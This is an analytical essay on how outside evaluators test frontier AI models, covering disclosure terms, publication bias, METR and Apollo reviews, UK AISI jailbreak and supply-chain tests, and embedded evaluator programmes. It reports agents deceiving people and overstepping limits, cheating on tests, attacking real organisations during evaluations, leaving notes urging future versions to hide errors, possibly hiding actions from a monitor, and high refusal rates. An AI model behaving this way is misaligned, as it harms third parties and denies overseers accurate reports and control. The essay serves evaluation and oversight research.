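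The definition of confidential information matters even more. It includes the outputs of any "non-public model" and any work the evaluator produced by using one, and it treats each version and snapshot separately. Once OpenAI releases a model, evaluators can test the public version and publish freely. But a helpful-only version or an early checkpoint may never become public, so evaluators can still need approval to publish results from it after the launch. Those results are often the best evidence of what a model could do without its safeguards. In another excerpt, confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, and SecureBio may have negotiated better terms.

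METR disclosed the terms of its work on GPT-5.6 Sol in some detail. OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought, a guide to using its Codex software with the model, answers to a questionnaire about risk, and information about internal incidents. Under the taxonomy, this is black-box model access with some valuable extra information.

In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the post. METR says it had an informal understanding that the review covered confidentiality and intellectual property, not conclusions about safety. METR did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on private information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

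That right covered some of the most important parts of the post. METR based its judgement that Sol was not far ahead of other models partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared privately, and it based its reassurance about OpenAI's monitoring on the incidents. Both conclusions were favourable, so OpenAI had little reason to block them. If the scores had been alarming, METR would have needed OpenAI's permission to explain why it was alarmed.

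OpenAI approved some unflattering material, including METR's finding that Sol cheated unusually often. This is decent evidence that the company respected the informal understanding, but it doesn't show how OpenAI would have handled a conclusion that threatened the release.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR had obtained better publication terms for a broader study a few weeks earlier. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which came out in May, covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and a wide range of private information about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided which of their private information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which the companies had no right to approve.

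METR examined whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission. It considered means (what the agents can do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether they could get past the safeguards). It concluded that agents in February and March 2026 plausibly had all three to start a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust. According to METR's later summary, they couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

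The evidence on motive is mixed. Agents that faced hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to finish it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no case in which agents had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. An agent that breaks rules to pass a test might start a small rogue deployment without any larger plan. The Hugging Face incident in July, in which agents in an OpenAI test organised an attack to fool a scorer, fits this description fairly well.

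METR could not have reached this conclusion by querying the models alone. For example, its view that monitoring the models' written reasoning was likely to work depended partly on information from the companies about how they built the models. METR says the deeper access let it put a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed.

The terms still left the companies with a lot of control. A company could leave the project without public notice until it approved the use of its private information. The companies could also redact or anonymise that information, and METR mentioned only the redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR acknowledged that this judgement was subjective, and that the companies had removed some interesting supporting details without a specific note in the text. It also sent them a draft a week before publication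 and made minor edits in response to their comments.

METR was unusually open about how its dependence on good working relationships with the companies affected its decisions. It says this influenced both the project's design and smaller judgement calls. It set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies.

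Leaving out a claim one can't defend is good practice under any terms, though METR may have applied a stricter standard to unflattering claims than to flattering ones. Readers can't check this because they don't see what it left out. METR stands by its conclusions, and nothing in the report suggests they are wrong. But its statement that it didn't change its conclusions or tone after OpenAI reviewed the Sol post is less reassuring because an evaluator who wants to be invited back may soften a draft before the company sees it.

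### How true reports can leave a false impression

When companies can leave a study silently, the public record can be biased even if every published sentence is accurate. Suppose ten companies join a study, the evaluator finds serious problems at three, and two of those three leave quietly. The public report covers the remaining eight companies and lists serious problems at one, a rate of 12.5% when the true rate was 30%. Readers can't correct the figure because they don't know that ten companies took part.

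METR's executive summary names the four companies that stayed, but readers can't tell from it whether a fifth joined and left. This probably has a limited effect on METR's main conclusion, which is only about those four companies. An undisclosed exit could be more misleading if readers took the report as describing how AI companies in general manage their internal agents.

Unpublished evaluations cause the same problem. Suppose that evaluators carry out 100 evaluations, of which 20 are alarming and 80 reassuring, and that companies allow publication of half the alarming ones and 90% of the reassuring ones:

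| | Alarming | Reassuring | Share that is alarming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All evaluations | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Published | 10 | 72 | 12% |
| Unpublished | 10 | 8 | 56% |

The public record makes alarming results look a little over half as common as they are. If readers knew that an evaluation had been done but not published, they could infer a 56% chance, in this example, that its results were alarming. In practice, they often don't know about the evaluation.

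The bias comes from the difference between the two publication rates. If companies let evaluators publish only half of all evaluations, but chose that half without regard to the results, 20% of the published ones would still be alarming. So a company could remove most of the bias by agreeing before the tests start what the evaluator may publish, even if that isn't everything. It would also help to announce each evaluation at the start, as medical researchers do when they register a clinical trial.

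Nobody outside the companies knows how large the real difference is. At least some bad results do get published. Anthropic let Apollo publish its comparison of the early and final versions of Claude Opus 4, although Apollo had recommended against releasing the early one. Some evaluators also choose not to publish everything they find. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that the government evaluators CAISI and UK AISI prefer to keep the full findings of some of their tests private.

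Some of the bias would remain even if everyone acted in good faith. An evaluator that finds a model can't help anyone make a virus more dangerous can publish the result and most of its method, but if the model can help, publishing the details might help someone do it. Evaluators can reduce this problem by publishing the overall verdict and withholding the details. SecureBio does something similar when it redacts hazardous material and reports whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions.

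A company's summary of outside findings can also mislead even if every sentence is true. For example, it could report nine tests of dangerous capability that a model failed and omit a tenth that it passed. OpenAI and Google have the final say over how their own documents describe outside findings, though OpenAI checks its summaries with the evaluators for accuracy. Where public disclosure is appropriate, SecureBio publishes its own report or statement alongside the company's to keep its findings from being taken out of context.

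### Why companies keep things confidential

Companies have good reasons to keep some things private. An evaluator that can fine-tune a model and inspect its filters learns how to bypass the safeguards, and a leak would give attackers the same knowledge. Charnock and colleagues point out that token probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design. An evaluator that works for several rivals might also unintentionally pass trade secrets between them. RUSI (2026), a Google-supported study by a British defence and security think tank, maps types of access against these risks.

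Confidentiality also lets evaluators see more. OpenAI shared its internal incidents with METR under a non-disclosure agreement, and might not have if METR had been free to publish all of them. METR considers it very reasonable for developers to check reports for sensitive technical information. An evaluator that insisted on complete freedom to publish might be able to test only the public product, with its filters on and the raw reasoning hidden.

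These reasons justify protecting secrets, such as a filter's design, but not vetoing an evaluator's conclusions, such as that the filter is weak. Most of the security risks have practical remedies. Charnock and colleagues suggest letting evaluators work through an interface that keeps the model on the company's servers, with temporary accounts and a record of everything they do. For the most sensitive material, evaluators could work on the company's premises. These measures take staff time, and some of the newer technical tools are still too slow or cumbersome for large-scale use. But companies can offer fine-tuning and token probabilities without those tools, as OpenAI has done in the past for outsiders using some of its models.

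The companies' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), says outside assessments can complement internal ones "where appropriate". As long as testing is voluntary, the company decides when they are appropriate, and can withdraw access from an evaluator that pushes too hard for better terms. A reader made this point in a comment on METR's summary of its risk report, arguing that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

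Draft EU rules would give the European Commission access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and the computers that run it, along with every level of access the company gives its own employees, according to the Future of Life Institute (2026), which welcomed the draft. This is at least as much access as AL3, but the rules wouldn't by themselves give any to METR or SecureBio.

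According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. The auditor would see unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the law, and the company couldn't tie the auditor's pay to the outcome. The audit would check whether the company follows its own safety framework, not how dangerous its models are. Whatever the result, the company would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

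## Is external testing worth its costs?

OpenAI offers to pay every outside organisation that assesses its models. Some decline, and OpenAI says that no payment depends on the result. The company may learn about faults its own staff missed, and it gets results that customers and governments may trust more than its own. External testing also takes staff time, causes delay and risks leaks. In 2026, several safety tests also led to attacks on uninvolved organisations.

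### Why bring in outsiders?

A developer's own testers work for a company that wants to launch its product. This can affect their judgement even if nobody pressures them, because people tend to trust tests they built themselves. OpenAI cites protection against "self-confirmation" as one reason for outside assessment. In the RUSI study of security risks, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) add that the pace and commercial pressure of AI development can give well-meaning developers blind spots.

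An evaluator that a company chooses and pays isn't fully independent. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to disclose their financial ties and work on standard terms, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. They also want cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, and new ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

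Outsiders may also know things that the company doesn't. In 2024, UK AISI argued that state evaluators are uniquely able to bring national security information into their tests. An AI company can hire virologists and hackers, but it usually can't read secret intelligence about what a hostile group already knows how to do. But the public can't check a result that depends on classified information.

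Other expertise is easier to share. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI gave biology experts a helpful-only model and had them try their own scenarios. The experts rated how much the model would help someone like themselves compared with a novice. OpenAI used their ratings alongside its automated tests.

A further argument is that different people use different methods. Suppose that a company's tests catch 80% of a model's serious flaws and an outsider's tests catch 50%. If the two sets of tests miss flaws independently of each other, the share that gets past both is:

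0.20 × 0.50 = 10%

Suppose a company's tests miss 20% of flaws. An outside tester who catches half of those reduces the share that get through to 10%. But if the outsider's tests are so similar that they catch only flaws the company also catches, 20% still get through. The outsider's value for safety therefore depends on how many flaws it catches that the company missed, not on how many it finds in total. Differences in method can affect what a test finds. For example, standard evaluations cap the computing power an agent may use, and UK AISI found that raising the cap changes the measured capability.

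Brundage and colleagues see the main benefit of AI audits as giving the public claims it can trust. Many of the relevant details should stay confidential, and most readers couldn't interpret them, so companies can't solve the problem just by publishing more. Investors face the same problem with company accounts, and they rely on auditors who see the private records and publish a verdict. Brundage and colleagues argue that AI audits would also help the companies, because customers would have better grounds for using AI in high-stakes work.

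Several of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would probably get more work if companies took this advice. The argument could still be right, but the record of what outsiders have found is better evidence.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half. A version of Claude Opus 4 played the users and made up unusual situations. Opus 4 also graded the conversations, normally without knowing which model it was grading.

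OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often cooperated with plainly harmful requests when a system prompt encouraged them to. They gave detailed advice on improvised bombs and on attacking sporting events, usually after a direct request. The reasoning model o3 was much more cautious. Overall, Bowman and colleagues judged o3 and o4-mini to be at least as well aligned as Anthropic's own models. This favourable result is fairly credible because Anthropic had no commercial reason to flatter a competitor.

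In its half of the exercise, OpenAI (2025) found that the Claude 4 models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in its tests for invented facts. They resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini, though part of this gap came from mistakes by OpenAI's automated grader. In one jailbreak test, Claude did about as well as o3 once OpenAI accounted for those mistakes.

OpenAI concluded that reasoning models tended to do best across the exercise. But Claude Opus 4 did worse on OpenAI's scheming tests with reasoning on than off, so reasoning doesn't make every model safer in every respect.

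All of these models were already on the market, so the exercise couldn't have influenced their release. Access was also fairly limited. Each company used the other's public API with some filters relaxed, and Anthropic couldn't run tests that depend on a model's private reasoning.

It is hard to tell what Anthropic's tests changed at OpenAI. OpenAI wrote that the problems Anthropic found generally matched its existing research priorities. It also pointed to improvements in GPT-5, launched in August 2025, but credited the progress on misuse partly to its own new training method. If that account is right, Anthropic's findings probably changed little at OpenAI. They were still useful to outside readers, who could compare OpenAI's claims with a competitor's published results.

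### METR reviews Anthropic's case for Opus 4.6

METR began its official review of Anthropic's Sabotage Risk Report for Claude Opus 4.6 on February 11, 2026, six days after the model's release, so its findings could not have affected the launch. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report and answered more than two dozen questions.

In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agree with Anthropic's main conclusion that the risk of a catastrophe caused largely by the model's misaligned actions is "very low but not negligible". They are less satisfied with the argument for it, which rests on four general claims:

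| Anthropic's claim | METR's rating of the reasoning | Does METR agree? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's current training is unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent goals of its own | Sufficient | Yes |
| The alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Sufficient | Yes |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Significant issues | Uncertain |
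| Opus 4.6 has limited ability to reason secretly and plan far ahead, so it would struggle to do ambitious harm under Anthropic's safeguards | Significant issues | Yes |

The doubt about the third claim weakens the second, because an assessment that finds no dangerous goals is much less reassuring if the model might be able to hide them. METR expected Opus 4.6 to recognise many of Anthropic's artificial scenarios. It also knew of misbehaviour that the assessment had not caught. For example, METR found cheating in 19 runs when it measured the model's time horizon, compared with 5 for Opus 4.5, though it had used different infrastructure and checks for the two models.

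METR also objected to the evidence that Opus 4.6 wasn't capable enough to be dangerous. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees believed the model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Five of them had first answered that this was likely or already possible, but changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR worried that the follow-up had put pressure on them. Anthropic had disclosed the original answers in its system card, so METR was objecting to how the risk report summarised them.

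Some of the most useful details came from private correspondence. Anthropic told METR that its test of whether Opus 4.6 could complete a suspicious side task unnoticed had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. The correction made the model look slightly safer, but it also made METR a little more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments. Anthropic also disclosed that an automated scan for training tasks that reward power-seeking had failed on 4% of them. Staff then did a basic manual check of those tasks, which removed most of METR's concern.

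METR sent Anthropic a draft review on February 25, and Anthropic returned a revised risk report on March 3. METR then dropped two significant issues and six minor ones from its updated review. The revisions improved Anthropic's argument, not the model, but could still matter because Anthropic intended parts of the argument to cover future models too. METR also made practical recommendations, such as raising the share of internal coding sessions that Anthropic monitors from 10% to nearly 100%.

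METR agreed partly because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, and wrote that it would have been less confident otherwise. A reviewer working before launch wouldn't have had that evidence. Bowman and colleagues were similarly reassured by the time OpenAI's models had been in use. If other reviewers also rely on this kind of evidence, reviews before release will tend to be less certain than reviews after it, even with the same access.

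Anthropic could veto publication, but the only redaction was one minor point that METR rephrased. METR (2026) published both versions of the review and recommends the one that covers Anthropic's original report. This lets readers see which faults an outsider had to point out.

Two months later, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of automating AI research. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. Any careful reader of the report could have made this objection without running a new test, but METR had the time and standing to raise it with Anthropic.

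### UK AISI's jailbreaks and supply-chain tests

UK AISI's work on the GPT-5.6 safeguards is the clearest evidence that outsiders find flaws a developer has missed. The institute kept finding universal jailbreaks despite OpenAI's own large automated search. OpenAI describes both the findings and its repairs in the system card, so this work had influenced the safeguards by the time OpenAI published it.

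These repairs have limited value if the next tester can quickly find another jailbreak. Raconteur, a business magazine, reported that UK AISI had found jailbreaks in all 22 models it tested. The institute had anonymised the models, so customers couldn't use the results to choose between them. Finding and fixing jailbreaks still makes attacks harder, but it doesn't show that the safeguards are secure.

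UK AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra contradict part of OpenAI's general message. The tests concern supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people's programs depend on. According to OpenAI's system card, Astra attacked simulated outside projects in 12% of runs, or 0.4% with a more explicit ban on internet access. UK AISI reported in a September 28 post that Astra engages in such activity more often than earlier OpenAI models.

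In the same card, OpenAI describes Astra as better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope, and its coding simulation supports this description. Both findings can be true, since a model may behave better in ordinary coding and worse in a hacking challenge. But OpenAI's coding results alone would have given too favourable a picture of Astra as a hacking tool.

OpenAI had UK AISI's results before the release on September 3 and included them in the card. It left them out of the launch announcement, according to the security company Socket's blog post *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. UK AISI published its own post 25 days after the release.

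External testing's effect on OpenAI's decisions is hard to trace. OpenAI launched Astra with a relevant safeguard, automated monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever customers' versions use tools, but it attributes the monitoring's design to its own experience using Astra internally. On September 9, OpenAI added a warning to the card that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in all settings.

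The more explicit ban in the instructions cut the rate of attacks by a factor of 30. This is probably the most practical lesson, because customers can write such bans without waiting for OpenAI to retrain the model.

### What testing costs the developer

Hurel and colleagues list seven security risks of outside access, including theft of the model, accidental exposure, stolen login details and access that continues after the work has ended. They rate the risks for six kinds of access, from simple queries to the model's internals. The ratings are indicative judgements based on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, not counts of past leaks. Both evaluators and AI companies took part.

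Temporary accounts and similar controls can limit many of these risks. The developer's own employees pose most of the same risks, and they usually far outnumber the outside evaluators. But an evaluator may be a small organisation with weaker security than the developer, which would make it an attractive target for a foreign intelligence service. This is a good reason to secure the deepest access very carefully, but a weak argument against letting outsiders query a model that millions of customers will soon be able to query.

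Evaluators can also leak their own secrets. In April 2026, UK AISI described running OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite the institute's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. An evaluator that works for several competing companies would need to keep clues to this kind of information away from the models it tests.

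Staff time is a smaller cost, at least for the kind of review METR did. That review took about three weeks and used a small team and a shared chat channel, while Anthropic's staff answered questions and revised their report. OpenAI found its tests of Claude straightforward to run and thought standard software would make future exchanges easier. Brundage and colleagues expect automation to lower some auditing costs, but they accept that costs rise with the level of assurance and that some will never go away.

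Delay is more serious. OpenAI published the GPT-5.6 system card on July 9, 2026, and released Astra eight weeks later. If OpenAI had waited for outside testers to spend 20 business days with the final version of Astra, the gap would have been twelve weeks. A competitor that didn't wait could have used the extra four weeks to win customers. Customers would also have waited longer for a model that can find security flaws in their software.

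A company can reduce the delay by letting outsiders start testing on earlier checkpoints and leaving only a short comparison for the end. A common rule would also help, because no developer would fall behind its competitors by waiting if all of them had to wait. But the rule would have to cover all the leading companies, since a company that fears a foreign competitor gains little from a rule that binds only domestic ones. Brundage and colleagues want incentives that reach all frontier developers, including those abroad, and this may be the hardest part of their proposal.

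### Too few testers and too much trust

There may not be enough competent evaluators to test every important model. Suppose that five companies each release four major models a year, that each model needs testing in four risk areas, and that each area takes five people 20 business days:

5 × 4 × 4 × 5 × 20 = 8,000 working days

At 220 working days a year, that is only about 36 full-time staff. In practice the number would have to be much higher, because launches bunch together, a virologist can't take over a hacking test, and the estimate leaves no time for building new tests, which takes the longest. Cooling-off periods would protect evaluators' independence but make the shortage worse, because much of the expertise is inside the AI companies.

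External testing is still worth doing when evaluators are scarce, but they need to set priorities. They could spend most of their time on models much more capable than their predecessors and do brief checks on the rest. If a law required deep audits of every model before there were enough auditors, companies would probably get shallow audits instead.

A shallow test can be worse than none if it makes people less careful. A customer who reads that a government institute tested a model may assume that the institute approved it. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to make clear how much an audit can support:

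| Level | What the auditor does | Feasible now? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 | Examines a particular system for a limited time, relying heavily on the company's information | Yes; the best of current practice |
| AAL-2 | Sees more private information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company | Recommended as a near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes fewer of the company's claims for granted and covers more of its systems and processes | No |
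| AAL-4 | Checks continuously, and can rule out significant deception by the company | No |

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state the assumptions behind each conclusion and to withdraw any conclusion whose assumptions no longer hold, because a change to the model can make an audit misleading within days or weeks.

Labels like these would help investors, insurers and regulators, who have reasons to read an audit closely, but would do less for someone who sees only a launch announcement. The levels also show how far auditing has to go, because no audit feasible today could rule out that the company has seriously deceived its auditor.

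Mandatory testing could also favour large firms. If an audit costs $1 million, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.01% of its revenue on the audit, while a company with $50 million spends 2%. Large companies can more easily afford staff to deal with the auditors, too.

This problem depends largely on how a rule is written. A rule could exempt models well below the frontier or set lighter requirements for them. Brundage and colleagues, for example, recommend AAL-2 only for the leading developers. Small firms might also gain from outside testing. Hurel and colleagues note that the Frontier Model Forum lists adding to a developer's own testing capacity as one function of outside assessment, and a start-up without a biosecurity team needs that help more than OpenAI does. But a small company that builds a very capable model can cause as much harm as a large one, so size alone is a poor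 reason for an exemption.

### Tests that reached real targets

In July 2026, agents in a UK AISI cyber evaluation took action against real people and organisations. In one run, an agent submitted code containing hidden instructions to a software project, and a second agent then posed as someone who had reviewed the code. The evaluation had the ordinary purpose of comparing a new simulated network with an existing one, and it tested seven models on both. UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' cyber filters. Willison found the attacks unsurprising under those conditions.

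UK AISI said it exists to uncover this kind of behaviour in a controlled evaluation. The behaviour was worth discovering, but an evaluation is not well controlled if its agents can contact strangers on the internet. The people the agents targeted had not agreed to take part.

Misconfigured tests, some run with an outside contractor, also let Anthropic's models reach real organisations. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that UK AISI and a second independent tester both disclosed incidents on August 4 in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic had tried to compromise third parties' systems and had sometimes succeeded.

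These incidents are an argument against careless testing, whoever does it. The most serious known case, the break-in at Hugging Face, began in OpenAI's own test, so a ban on outside testers would not have prevented it. Still, each outside evaluator adds another place where a capable model runs without its filters. When a developer and a contractor run a test together, each may also assume the other has checked the network.

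Some of the remedies are routine. In August, OpenAI promised to recommend security controls to outside partners that run its higher-risk tests. On October 1, UK AISI described changes to its own security and said it had more work to do.

A more fundamental remedy is to simulate the internet as well as the target network, as in the Astra tests. UK AISI learned that Astra would attack outside projects, and no real project was put at risk. The result is harder to interpret, because Astra often considered that its environment might be simulated. For hacking tests this drawback seems worth accepting, at least until evaluators can show that they can contain a model with real internet access.

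### What are the two sides disagreeing about?

Some of these disagreements are about facts. Companies could do a lot to settle how often outsiders find flaws that developers miss by publishing outside findings and marking which ones their own staff had already recorded. OpenAI said that the problems Anthropic found generally matched OpenAI's research priorities, but that doesn't show which of them its own staff had already found. Companies and evaluators could also report leaks and escapes to a shared register, so that people could compare actual incidents with the RUSI workshop's estimates. Researchers could also study whether a four-day test makes customers more or less careful.

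Even if everyone accepted the same figures, they would still disagree about who should pay for safety. Suppose a four-week delay would prevent one serious incident in every 20 releases. The company and its customers would bear the cost of waiting, while many of the people it protected would never use the model. People who think a developer should pay to avoid harming strangers will want the delay, while those who think the public should pay for its own protection may prefer a tax-funded government institute and may object to making the company wait at all.

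Exempting small firms from external testing saves them money but leaves the public with more of the risk. It should be easier to decide who pays when a test damages an outside organisation, because that organisation had no say in the test. The developer or evaluator that ran the test should pay, though the two may still argue about how to divide the bill.

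## Do evaluators inside the company solve the problem?

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company but belongs to an outside organisation, and has continuing access to the company's models, records and staff. Pre-release testers usually see only a nearly finished model, for a short time before launch. For example, when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it queried the model remotely and relied on OpenAI's answers for much of the other information it needed.

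An embedded evaluator can also examine how the company trained a model, what the model has done in internal use and how staff reacted to warning signs. This work can continue after a launch. METR had already made its evaluations less dependent on launches by designing its Frontier Risk Report as a periodic assessment of whole companies.

### Checking a claim about training

Apollo Research, one of the four organisations that signed agreements with OpenAI in November 2026, wants outsiders to carry out "training-run assessments". In these, Apollo would study intermediate checkpoints, the model's attempts at training tasks, the rewards the model received, and how the developer responded to signs of trouble.

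At OpenAI, a team of six from Apollo has four months to assess four claims, according to the announcements that thezvi quotes:

- Training did not give the models an incentive for subversion, which means working covertly against their developers' intentions.
- Strong evaluations and red-teaming do not bring out subversion.
- The models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

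Apollo will publish one report on the claim about training and another on the other three.

To assess the claim about training, Apollo and OpenAI first agree on the models, periods and questions it covers. OpenAI then provides relevant code and datasets, and the results of reinforcement learning runs, including the model's reasoning and rewards where available. Apollo can also query intermediate checkpoints, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

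According to the same article, OpenAI has reported that during training, Sol began leaving notes advising its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from the user. An evaluator with the training records could check whether attempts containing such notes earned higher rewards.

Suppose that the model attempts one problem eight times. It leaves a note in two attempts, and the grader gives both of them 1 point. Of the six attempts without a note, three get 1 point and three get 0. The average reward is 5/8, or 0.625. Many forms of reinforcement learning strengthen attempts that beat the average for the same problem and weaken those that fall short:

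| Attempts | Average reward | Compared with the overall average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With a note | 1.0 | +0.375 |
| Without a note | 0.5 | −0.125 |

Training on this problem would push the model towards leaving notes, although nobody intended that. The two attempts may have succeeded for other reasons, but the same pattern across thousands of problems would be strong evidence against OpenAI's claim. The evaluator could then query checkpoints from before and after that stage of training to see whether the notes became more common. They might also learn from OpenAI's records of its interventions whether a fix stopped the behaviour or only made it harder to recognise.

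A test of the finished model might reveal the notes, but not where they came from. Apollo's claim about internal use has another advantage over a test, because the records come from real work, where there was no test for the model to recognise.

The claim about detectability is probably the most important of the four, because the findings on training and internal use depend on it. Readers will have to wait for the second report to find out how accurate it was.

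### The September pledges

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to slow the improvement of their models, with embedded evaluators as the first step in his plan. The same day, Sam Altman of OpenAI promised that his company would also have them, with "employee-like access". Microsoft's Satya Nadella welcomed the idea but cautioned that a handful of organisations shouldn't control oversight, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

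Six days later, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They set five conditions:

- **Independence.** AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators, have other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on the findings. Evaluators keep full editorial control.
- **Several evaluators.** Each company should embed more than one organisation, with different expertise, and let them say publicly where they disagree.
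- **Transparency.** Evaluators should be able to publish their findings, evidence and terms of access, and speak to the company's board without a filter. The company may redact only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety.
- **Protection from retaliation.** An unflattering finding should not expose evaluators to a retaliatory lawsuit or cost them their funding.
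- **Access.** Evaluators should see what senior employees doing comparable risk assessments see, and talk to relevant staff one to one.

Some signatories work for METR, Transluce and SecureBio, which would benefit if companies accepted these terms. But the signatories also include academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan, and the letter describes embedding evaluators as a complement to wider access for independent researchers.

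The exception for intellectual property could let a company redact much of an evaluator's evidence and still claim to meet the condition. Details of how a company trains its models are valuable to competitors, and they are also some of the best evidence about what training rewards.

### What the companies have agreed to

Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture on September 18, the day the letter came out. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. On October 15, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and access to internal systems. It also described three tiers of access for evaluators, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. In the lowest tier, evaluators investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. In the middle tier,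 they get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can publicly challenge. The top tier adds access similar to an employee's, and only METR has it so far.

OpenAI signed its agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of how models work internally. OpenAI says the programme also supports its commitments under the White House accord, a voluntary agreement that several AI companies signed in September.

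| Programme | Scope | Duration | Access | Funding | Right to publish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic and METR | Risk levels, incidents and company practices | Not stated | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors; no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | METR's own, from donations | No veto; narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question |
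| Anthropic and Accenture | Red-teaming, alignment and safeguards | Investment planned over five years | More limited than METR's for now | Anthropic pays Accenture directly | More limited than METR's for now |
| OpenAI and Apollo | Four claims about covert subversion | Four months | Selected models, checkpoints and training data; approved staff | Not stated | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
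| OpenAI and METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second study, of monitoring, is under discussion | Not stated | Samples of checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records | METR takes no payment | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests after training | Six weeks; about eight more planned for early 2027 | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents and some researchers | Not stated | No public results about models that are only used internally |
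| OpenAI and Goodfire | Monitoring, debugging and alignment of training runs | Not stated | Analysis of model internals | Not stated | Mainly reports to OpenAI's researchers; will also publish what it learns |

METR's terms at Anthropic are clearly the best in the table. METR also works with OpenAI, but under a much narrower agreement. Doubts about METR's competence can't easily explain the difference, which seems to come from what each company was willing to offer.

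Accenture has had less access than Anthropic first suggested. In September, Anthropic said that embedded specialists would have access "comparable to an employee's" but that the details were "still being worked out", according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. By October, it was starting newer partnerships with more limited access while it checked the evaluators' skills and ability to keep secrets. That precaution is sensible if Anthropic widens the access later.

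Google and Meta took part in METR's Frontier Risk Report, a fixed-term pilot that had some of the benefits of embedding evaluators in a company without their continuing presence.

### What the first inside work produced

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, tried out embedded evaluation at OpenAI from July 21 to August 11. Each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. OpenAI gave the researchers access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, but accompanied them on site and lent them devices that could not leave the premises.

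External evaluators found several weaknesses in OpenAI's AI monitoring system, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from it, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI says it has fixed those affecting its production safeguards, though the evaluators hadn't verified this. Someone querying a model from outside probably could not have found such flaws.

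The public learned much less than OpenAI did. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose that it had done so. They said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

The investigation of the Hugging Face incident was also brief, with six days on site. The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, or nearly 12,000 for each day on site, but the investigators still worked out how the agents had organised themselves and why. Six days may be enough to reconstruct an incident the company already knows about and has records of. Looking for incidents nobody has noticed takes longer, and is a better reason to have evaluators on site all year.

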